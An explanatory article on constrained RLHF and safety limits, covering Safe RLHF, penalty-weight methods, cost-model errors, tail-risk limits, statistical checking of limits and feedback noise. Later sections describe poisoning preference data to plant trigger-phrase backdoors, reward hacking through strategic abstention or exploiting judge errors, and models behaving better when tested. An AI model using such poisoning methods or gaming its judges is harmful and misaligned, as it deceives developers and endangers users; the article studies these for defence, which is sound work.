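The cost model therefore learns from harm comparisons between two answers and safety labels on single answers. The only aggregate feedback is the limit on average cost, which Dai and colleagues chose themselves. They first wrote a stricter rule, that no answer may have a cost above zero, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. They set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two.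 An average cost of −3 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers.

Their update rule for the price works on its logarithm, which keeps the price positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − b)

In the later rounds, α was 0.04, so a Lagrange multiplier of 1 would rise to 1.08 if the average cost were 2 points above the limit.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. On the team's test prompts, human reviewers found 53.1% of its answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Elo ratings from the reviewers' comparisons imply that people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These gains can't all be attributed to the limit, because each round also used new labels. From the second round on, researchers also added prompts they had written to provoke harmful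 answers.

A better test of the adjustable weight on cost is to compare it with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. This is surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the adjustable weight's final value should have the same optimum. The advantage may come from the path that training took, or the best fixed weight may lie between the ones they tried.

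Later work extended the approach to other kinds of model. *Safe RLHF-V*, for example, addresses chatbots that handle images as well as text.

### Keeping the final model near the limit

In October 2025, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced the moving price with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

expected reward − λ × max(0, expected cost − b)

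In the robot example, the even split is the unique best policy for any λ above 1. Up to an average of five complaints, each extra complaint brings an extra delivery and no penalty. Beyond five, the penalty for each extra complaint outweighs the delivery it brings. A constant penalty per complaint could not make the even split uniquely best. A penalty that starts at five can, but only because it applies to the average. If it applied to each day separately, the robot would always take route A for λ below 2 and always take route B for λ above 2.

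Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least Rmax/ε, where Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards of up to 10, a λ of 100 would keep the excess to at most 0.1. Breaking the limit can't gain more than the full range of rewards, so a large enough λ makes the penalty for exceeding it by more than ε outweigh the gain. But if rewards can be negative, as the theorem allows, their range can be as wide as 2 × Rmax, so λ must be twice as large as stated.

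The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial and did not use Rmax, so it is unclear how tight a bound applies to their trained models.

Li and colleagues (February 2026) still let the penalty weight change during training, but made its path steadier. Their method takes a trial step for both the policy and the weight, then goes back and takes the real step using gradients from the trial point. In the game with x and y, a method of this kind moves x and y about 0.5% closer to the solution at each step, instead of 0.5% further away.

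They prove that the last policy converges to the best one under three assumptions: a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded, and the base model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. This result applies when training can set the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy. The remaining gap depends on estimation error and how well the network can represent the policy.

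### Where a threshold gets its zero

Latham and Moharrami (April 2026) study a case where two groups of people compare the same answers. The developer wants to maximise the average reward of the main users while keeping the average reward of a protected group above a minimum. Training is offline, meaning it uses a fixed set of comparisons.

A minimum reward is meaningful only if the reward scale has a fixed zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a model could pass or fail the same minimum depending on an arbitrary choice of zero. In Safe RLHF, the yes-or-no safety labels fix the zero. Latham and Moharrami mention another solution, which is to require a minimum improvement over the base model, a difference that the choice of zero does not affect.

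Their guarantees require a strictly feasible policy and a base model that gives every answer some probability. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the comparisons must vary enough to identify every weight. The developer must also be able to compute the tilted probabilities exactly, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption for open-ended text.

The bound on the error in the estimated rewards shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it grows quickly with B, the largest reward that the model allows. Raising B from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 43 times as large, so guaranteeing the same precision takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons. When one answer is far better than another, almost everyone chooses it, so the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

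Latham and Moharrami also show how to check in advance whether a minimum is achievable. They estimate the average reward of the policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward for the protected group, then subtract a margin for error. If the estimated average is 0.8, the margin is 0.1 and the minimum is 0.6, then a strictly feasible policy exists that exceeds the minimum by at least 0.1.

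### Applying the limit at inference time

A developer can also apply a limit without retraining the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published a method in July 2026 that works in three steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the base model, and score each answer for reward r and cost c.
2. Weight each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), and find the price λ at which the weighted average cost equals the limit. A higher price never raises the average cost, so a binary search finds the right one.
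3. For each new prompt, generate 20 answers and return the one with the highest r − λc.

The theory assumes that scores are bounded and that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated Lagrange multiplier, but the bound is too loose to be useful with 20 answers per prompt. Even if β is 1 and rewards, costs and multipliers are at most 1 in absolute value, one term in the bound on the average cost is about 345. The average cost itself can only lie between −1 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

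Their experiments are better evidence. This table shows how the price changed as they tightened the limit for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on average cost | Price | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The method met every achievable limit, usually with average cost slightly below it. Chittepu and colleagues chose a penalty weight at the high end of their estimates to allow for differences between the calibration prompts and later ones.

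The result is very sensitive to the limit. The Lagrange multiplier measures how much reward, net of the KL penalty, the developer loses per point of tightening. At a limit of −4, tightening by another 0.1 loses about 0.06 points. At −4.5, it loses about 1.7. The multiplier climbs this steeply because, as it rises, the average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of the costs divided by β. Once the highest-cost answers have lost most of their weight, the rest have similar costs, so raising the multiplier further changes little. A limit of −5 can't be met even by choosing the least harmful of the 20 answers every time.

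In the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for another small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. They chose a looser limit for Qwen because its average cost started higher. They therefore based the limits on what each model could achieve, not on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

Safe RLHF still gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so avoiding retraining meant accepting a worse one. The calibrated price clearly helped when the judges were reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with the price. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, citing a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings of the two, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. That is plausible, but the other judges aren't an independent check, because they were trained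 on labels much like those behind the scores that the method optimises.

### Errors in the cost model

Training applies the limit to the cost model's estimates, so an error in the estimates changes the limit on the true costs. If the cost model overestimates every cost by half a point, a limit of −4 on the estimates is a limit of −4.5 on the true costs. In the Llama experiment, that shift would raise the Lagrange multiplier from 0.61 to 17.37. If the cost model underestimates every cost by half a point, the true limit is −3.5 and the multiplier would be 0.07.

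Real cost models make larger and less uniform errors. Dai and colleagues trained one cost model on data from all three rounds. On test data, it correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or harmful and correctly predicted 70% of the harm comparisons.

Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors on their own prompts. They scored 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model with the Safe RLHF cost model, which marked only 94 as safe, and with their own cost model, which marked 786 as safe. Human experts agreed that 714 of those 786 were safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model must have rejected at least 620 safe answers. These counts don't show how many harmful answers each model correctly rejected.

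They give two explanations. One is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It marked as unsafe an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. The other is that harm comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so training can push the cost of the least safe of several harmless answers above zero. They trained their replacement on 2,500 examples, using only safe-or-unsafe labels.

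Human judges compared Pandit and colleagues' chatbot with a Safe RLHF chatbot on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, their chatbot won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. But it used both a new cost model and the fixed penalty, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

Another response is to do without a cost model. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue that errors in separate reward and cost models compound in long tasks such as driving. Their method trains the policy directly on pairwise comparisons and on yes-or-no safety labels for short segments of behaviour. It scores each segment based on how much more likely the policy is than a reference policy to produce it, and uses the score to classify the segment as safe or unsafe. The constraint requires the average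 probability of a correct classification to be at least δ. In simulated control tasks, the method was at least as safe as methods that had access to the true costs. However, δ limits classification errors on past behaviour, so a person cannot directly express a limit such as "at most one collision per thousand trips" as a value of δ.

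## What an average can hide

Even if a cost model scored every answer correctly, a chatbot could stay within a limit on average cost and still give many harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two answers scored on Safe RLHF's scale, where a positive cost means an answer is unsafe. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other 5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

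### Compensation

Safe RLHF's cost scale makes it easy for a model to offset dangerous answers by being even more cautious on prompts where it was already safe. An answer with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance of being harmful, so lowering its cost to −10 makes it only slightly safer. But that reduction lets another answer's cost rise from −3 to 4 without changing the average, even though that answer's chance of being harmful goes from 5% to 98%.

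Peng and colleagues looked for this effect in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under a limit on average cost helped little. Near the end, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe. The Lagrangian method should produce this result, because the penalty weight falls once the average is below the limit, and training then concentrates on helpfulness.

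Their remedy, called RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

average of max(cost, 0) = 0

For the two answers in the example, this average is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the model fails. The fixed penalty from Pandit and colleagues also takes a maximum with zero, but after averaging, so it would be zero for the same two answers. In RePO, safe answers affect training only through their helpfulness, while unsafe answers also add a penalty whose weight rises with the average excess and never falls.

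The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models scored the answers.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | −0.19 |
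| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Its average cost was almost seven points below the limit, yet the same cost model marked 23% of its answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues trained RePO on Llama with a learning rate 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, so comparing the two methods there doesn't isolate the effect of the rectified cost, although they treat it as if it does. RePO's limit also held only partly when the judge and prompts changed. On a separate set of prompts, GPT-4o rated 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

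The remedy reduces the gain in helpfulness. On Llama, RePO gained only 0.16 points, while SACPO gained 2.90 but left almost half of its answers unsafe. The usual guarantees also assume that some policy can keep the average strictly below the limit. No policy can do so when the limit is zero and the values being averaged are never negative, so the penalty weight may grow without bound. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weight, at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama, but at the cap the reward for some unsafe answers may still outweigh the penalty.

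False alarms also matter more under a strict limit. With an ordinary average, other answers can offset a safe answer that the cost model wrongly scores at 2, but RePO penalises it every time. Pandit and colleagues limit only the average because a limit on every sample would make training depend on the worst violation, which they consider brittle. That objection applies less to RePO, since it averages the excess costs. But an average excess can also hide whether violations are rare and severe or common and mild. If 1% of answers have a cost of 5 and the rest are safe, the average excess is 0.05, the same as if half of all answers had a cost of 0.1.

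### Groups inside the average

A yes-or-no feature prevents very safe answers from earning extra credit, but a low error rate for one group of people can still offset a high rate for another. An overall error rate of 5% can mean 1% for nine tenths of users and 41% for the rest, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. Each group can be given its own limit, but the same problem can reappear within a group.

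*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every black woman and every white man gets a negative result, but a regulator who compared only men with women, and black people with white people, would find no difference.

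Adding a constraint for each combination quickly becomes unmanageable, since 18 yes-or-no attributes produce more than 260,000 of them. Equal error rates for every conceivable group are also impossible, because one such group consists of exactly the people the classifier got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by a simple rule, such as having a weighted sum of attributes above some threshold.

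Kearns and colleagues prove that even finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no fast method solves in every case. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, so Kearns and colleagues train an "auditor" to search for the group with the largest violation. They then retrain the classifier with a penalty for that group and repeat both steps, so only the groups that the auditor finds need a penalty.

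The auditor measures a violation as

share of the population in the group × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

For the users with a 41% error rate, this is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. The weighting keeps tiny groups, whose measured rates are mostly noise, from dominating the search, but it also gives small groups little protection. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population can never violate it, even if the classifier is wrong about every member.

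Kearns and colleagues tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly concerning race. One resulting classifier violated this constraint by 0.025 and had an error rate of about 12%, while another had no violation and an error rate of about 21%. Labelling every community low-crime would give an error rate of 30%, so removing the violation gave up about half of the improvement over that rule. Many other classifiers fell between these two in both violation and error.

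The follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested the method on four datasets and reported large improvements in fairness for a mild loss of accuracy. It also compared the method with a simpler one that equalises rates only for single attributes, such as race or gender alone. The simpler method often left substantial violations in combined groups, so the checkerboard pattern occurs in practice. Both papers measured results on their training data, so they show how the constraints affect accuracy there, but not whether the equal rates would hold for new people. The auditor can also miss violations, so a finding of "no violation" doesn't prove there are none.

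### Misdirected features

A constraint controls what a program counts, which may differ from what a person meant. With Khalifa and colleagues' pronoun counts, for example, a biography of a man could count towards the target for women if it said enough about his wife. Liu and colleagues mention traffic control, where engineers who care about commute time might train on average speed instead. A system could raise the average speed on a motorway by holding cars at the entrance, which would lengthen those drivers' commutes.

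Error rates have a similar weakness when they cover only the questions a model answers. Suppose a model makes 2 errors on 80 easy questions and 8 on 20 hard ones, for an error rate of 10%. If it declines the hard questions, its error rate falls to 2.5%, but its correct answers fall from 90 to 78. *Better Call Reward* (2026) treats strategic abstention by legal reasoning models as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A second constraint, on the share of questions answered, would prevent a model from lowering its error rate this way.

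No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model towards a target rate and shown that the classifier's count changed while a human count did not. The available evidence is about how much the two counts differ. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for AI models that process audio, had people and an AI judge label the same 500 answers.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
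| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

All 43 false alarms began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. Suppose a model's answers looked like this sample and a developer limited the number the judge could flag. The model could lower the flagged rate from 45% to 37% by ending those 43 refusals after the first sentence. There would still be 186 unsafe answers, and users would lose 43 useful explanations.

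*SARSteer* argues that its judge errs towards calling answers unsafe, so its figures are an upper limit on the true rate of unsafe answers. That is reasonable for a model that nobody has optimised against the judge, but less reliable as a general rule, because the judge missed three unsafe answers. These are only 1.1% of the 274 answers it accepted, but a selection process could favour them. If a system collected 20 accepted answers and returned the most helpful, and the missed unsafe answers always looked the most helpful, it would return an unsafe answer about 20% of the time while the judge's count of unsafe answers stayed at zero.

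*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this kind of selection when both the reward and the safety filter are imperfect, and proposes limiting how much selection can amplify the filter's mistakes. For example, if selection could at most double any answer's probability, the 1.1% could become at most 2.2%. This limit doesn't remove the unsafe answers that the filter has accepted.

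An exact minimum-divergence update would be much less vulnerable. Suppose a developer uses an exponential tilt to reduce the share of answers the judge flags from 45% to 10%. The tilt preserves the proportions of safe and unsafe answers within both the flagged and the accepted groups, so the true share of unsafe answers falls from 37% to about 9%. The danger comes from further optimisation that favours the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a measure into systematic exploitation. If a developer combines a rate limit with a strong reward for helpfulness, the judge will probably become less accurate on the model's new answers.

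A second measurement, kept out of training, can serve as a safeguard. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends using such protected evidence to decide when to stop optimising prompts, and the same reasoning applies to rate limits. Reviewers could label a random sample of the final model's answers, including many that the classifier accepted. Checking only flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not the harms that the classifier missed.

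### Limits on prompts, probabilities and tails

Several other limits make it harder for good cases to hide bad ones. In this table, c is an answer's cost.

| Limit | Formula | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | average of c ≤ b | Costs that add up, such as money or delay | Good cases offset bad ones |
| Per-prompt average | average of c for prompt x ≤ b, for every x | Each kind of request needs its own protection | One limit for every possible prompt |
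| Probability of a bad case | P(c > t) ≤ p | A clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable | Ignores how far a case crosses the line |
| Average of the worst cases | average of c over the worst share α ≤ b | Some harms are far worse than others | Depends on rare cases that are hard to measure |

The average of the worst cases is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of 0 and the worst possible answer has a cost of 100. The three models below have the same average cost but different risks.

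| Model | Average cost | Share of costs above 10 | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer costs 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% of answers cost 20, the rest 0 | 1 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% of answers cost 100, the rest 0 | 1 | 1% | 20 | 100 |

The model with frequent moderate harms would fail a limit of 2% on the share of costs above 10, while the model with rare extreme harms would pass. CVaR for the worst 5% is the same for both models, but CVaR for the worst 1% differs. Anyone setting a CVaR limit therefore has to decide how rare a disaster it should detect.

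Training with a probability limit needs no new theory, because the limit is an aggregate constraint whose feature is 1 if the cost exceeds t and 0 if not. CVaR takes slightly more work. It equals the lowest value, over all choices of t, of

t + (average of max(c − t, 0)) / α

For a fixed t, this is again a limit on an average, so a developer can use constrained reinforcement learning and adjust t during training. RePO's rectified cost is the same average with t fixed at zero, so if the average rectified cost is 0.05, the average cost among the worst 5% of answers is at most 1.

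Per-prompt limits are harder to train with because each prompt may need its own penalty weight. Pandit and colleagues call tuning these weights tedious, and a developer can't tune one for a prompt that no user has sent yet. Limits on groups of similar prompts are a practical compromise, although good answers to some prompts in a group can still offset bad answers to others. Even if every prompt had its own limit of 2% harmful answers, two in a hundred people who ask the same question may still receive one.

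*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. The method ranks a model's answers from lowest to highest cost and compares each position with the same position for a reference model. The new model dominates the reference if its cost is no higher at any position. Developers can give the positions different weights. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives CVaR. Developers could give the worst answers more weight for a medical chatbot than for a general assistant. In experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.

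But the constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use in training is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires the total to reach a minimum, but doesn't subtract anything where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 10, while a new model has a cost of 0 on 99% of its answers and 1,000 on the other 1%. The two models have the same average cost, and the new model's worst answers have 100 times the cost of the reference answers. Yet its improvement is 9.9, almost the 10 that a model with a cost of 0 on every answer would get. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would catch this case, because the new model shows no improvement there.

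### Checking a limit

Someone has to check the finished model against whichever limit the developer chooses. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/n.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
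|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A model can meet the limit and still fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the middle row, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably must aim well below the limit or run a larger test that allows some failures.

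The trials must also be independent draws from the population the limit covers. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one question provides little evidence about other questions. Reviewers have to notice failures too. If they catch only half, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

Checking a 0.1% limit separately in 100 subgroups takes 300,000 trials, 100 times as many as checking it once overall, and about 5% of groups just above the limit would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 100 results together, a developer needs about 7,600 trials without a failure in each group, or 760,000 in total.

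Average costs are harder to check than rates because a few extreme cases can determine the average. If a model has a cost of 100 on 1% of its answers and 0 on the rest, its true average cost is 1. But a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing all of the high-cost ones, which would make the sample average 0.

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced a general way to build such checks into training, which they called the Seldonian framework. The user specifies a limit and the largest acceptable chance, δ, that the procedure will return a model that violates it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to Safe RLHF in three steps:

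1. Set aside part of the data for a final safety test.
2. Train a model on the rest, using a stricter constraint than the real one. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit, which makes the model more likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the model's average cost from the data set aside. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

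Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ set at 10%, and it never returned a model that violated the limit. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes support a failure rate below about 10%, so the result only just confirms the promised rate. The trials also used resampled versions of the same data, so they are less informative than 30 independent trials. Every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting one that violated the limit.

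They also tried five limits on average cost with Llama-3.2-3B, once each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while their method met all five. Their model's caution didn't appear to make it less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated their model's answer more helpful in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

The "high-confidence safety" guarantee covers only the average cost that the cost model assigns, so compensation and misdirected features remain possible. The main version of the test also assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, and rare extreme costs can break this assumption. In the example with costs of 100, a sample with no costly answers has a standard deviation of zero, so the upper bound would also be zero. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs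 only a known range of costs. If costs range from 0 to 100 and the sample again has no costly answers, it gives a bound of 10.7 with 100 answers and 1.7 with 4,000. These bounds are safer, but a developer would need a lot of data to show that an average is below 1.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a developer responds to each "No Solution Found" by training and testing another model on fresh data. If each of ten unsafe models has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The developer would have to make each test stricter to keep the overall risk at 10%.

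Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. But harmful requests may become more common, and users may reword them to get past the model's safeguards. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, any measured rate is also a less reliable guide to its behaviour after release.

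## Noise, poisoned labels and strategic reports

A model can pass every test of whether it stays within a limit and still do what nobody wanted, because the tests don't check whether people's feedback is right. People make honest mistakes, attackers tamper with data, and some people exaggerate to get the model they want. Aggregate constraints and pairwise labels are vulnerable to each of these problems in different ways.

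### Honest mistakes

Suppose 100 moderators each estimate what share of comments is abusive, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points in a random direction. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 1 point. But if all of them also overlook sarcasm, and so guess 5 points too low, the average will be 5 points too low however many moderators take part. The expected squared error of the average is

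(shared bias)² + (typical individual error)² / number of people

With these numbers, the two terms are equal at four people. Beyond that, adding moderators mostly makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Partly shared errors also limit how much extra moderators help. If the errors of any two moderators have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all read the same guidelines, even a million moderators do no better than ten independent ones. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, mentions tiredness as a possible cause of systematic error. Doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire, and labels may also get worse over long sessions.

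Random errors in pairwise labels don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose labellers click the wrong answer 10% of the time. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the recorded comparisons. Collecting more labels brings the recorded share closer to 58%, not 60%.

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
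| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The fitted score gaps are too small, especially the large ones, but the better answer still gets the higher score. A developer who knows the error rate e can correct for it, because the true share is (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e).

Random reviewing errors distort a rate near zero more than one near 50%. If reviewers misjudge 10% of answers at random, a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 2% appears to have a rate of 11.6%, because most of the errors are harmless answers marked as harmful. A true rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%. Limits close to zero therefore need much more careful reviewers than comparisons do.

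Shared biases can do more damage through pairwise labels than through aggregate constraints. Suppose labellers have no real preference between a long and a short answer, but pick the long one 55% of the time because it looks thorough. The fitted reward gap is 0.20. With β = 0.1 and a base model that gives each answer half the time, training makes the model give the long answer 88% of the time. If the same people had asked for 55% long answers when they wanted 50%, a model that met their constraint would be off by 5 percentage points.

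The same sensitivity appears when votes are close. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that RLHF without a KL penalty always gives whichever of two answers has slightly more support, so a few mistaken labels can move an answer from never being given to always being given. A KL penalty makes this change smaller. At β = 0.1, a rise in support from 49% to 51% raises the answer's share from 40% to 60%.

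Extra votes on each comparison help against careless clicks. If three labellers each make mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. They prove that an answer most people rank first then gets the highest score, which ordinary fitting doesn't guarantee. But given enough votes, this step makes a real 60/40 split look unanimous, so it suits questions with a right answer better than questions of taste. It also needs several labellers per comparison, and most comparisons have only one.

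### Poisoned preference labels

An attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt can do far more damage than careless labellers, with far fewer bad labels. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on RLHF in 2023. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how Rando and Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a model ignore its safety training. Another early attack, RankPoison, made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a chosen word, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

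Later attacks needed very little data. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 500 poisoned comparisons and 300 flipped labels.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effect varies between models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that 22 models would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The table shows how much more often some of the models then mentioned the target, averaged over the four targets.

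| Model | Rise in mentions with the trigger (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 78 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 82 |

Size offered no reliable protection. The larger Llama-2 model resisted better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen-2.5 model did worse.

Without the trigger phrase, most of the models mentioned the targets about as often as models trained on clean data, with a difference of less than 2 points. A limit on the overall rate of bad answers would therefore be a poor defence. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, misbehaving every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to a model's overall rate.

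Changing a model's behaviour in general may be harder than planting a backdoor. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them to mislead training. A backdoor probably needs less data because few honest labels are for prompts with the trigger, so few contradict the poisoned labels.

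In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence that doesn't require finding the corrupted labels. They study models that score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping one label in such a model shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. A defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping each label could do. The method discards the K comparisons that could do the most damage if flipped, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects.

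The test used 160,000 comparisons, with 30% of the labels flipped as a severe stress test, and measured how far each model diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, discarding comparisons cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack is the ideal case for the defence, which discards the same comparisons that the attacker flipped. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the best version combined the defence with a penalty on movement. Its divergence was 0.118, only 9% lower than the 0.130 achieved with the penalty alone.

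The defender also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method throws away good data. Yang and colleagues found that for small attacks, this loss of data and the penalty could together do more harm than the attack.

Other defences try to filter out suspicious labels. *SAFER* finds safety-related features in a reward model and uses them to identify the comparisons that matter most. A defender can use this to remove bad labels, but an attacker could use it to choose which labels to corrupt.

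### Tampering with a constraint

A rate is harder to shift by altering individual records. An attacker who controls 3% of the judgements in an audit can change the measured rate by at most 3 percentage points, but that may be enough to hide a violation of a tight limit. If 50 of 1,000 audited answers are harmful and the attacker relabels 30 of them as harmless, a model with a 5% rate appears to meet a 2% limit.

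An attacker who can edit the constraint can affect the whole model without touching any records, for example by changing "2%" to "20%", leaving Spanish prompts out of the population, or replacing the harm classifier with one that ignores medical advice. A modest edit can have a large effect if the limit is already close to the lowest average cost the model can reach, as in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment. An attacker can also poison the point labels on which developers usually train the classifier.

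On the other hand, a constraint is much easier to guard than a set of comparisons. A committee can read a number, a description of the population and the name of a classifier in a minute, but nobody can read 100,000 comparisons with the same care. A developer can also require two people to approve any change to the constraint.

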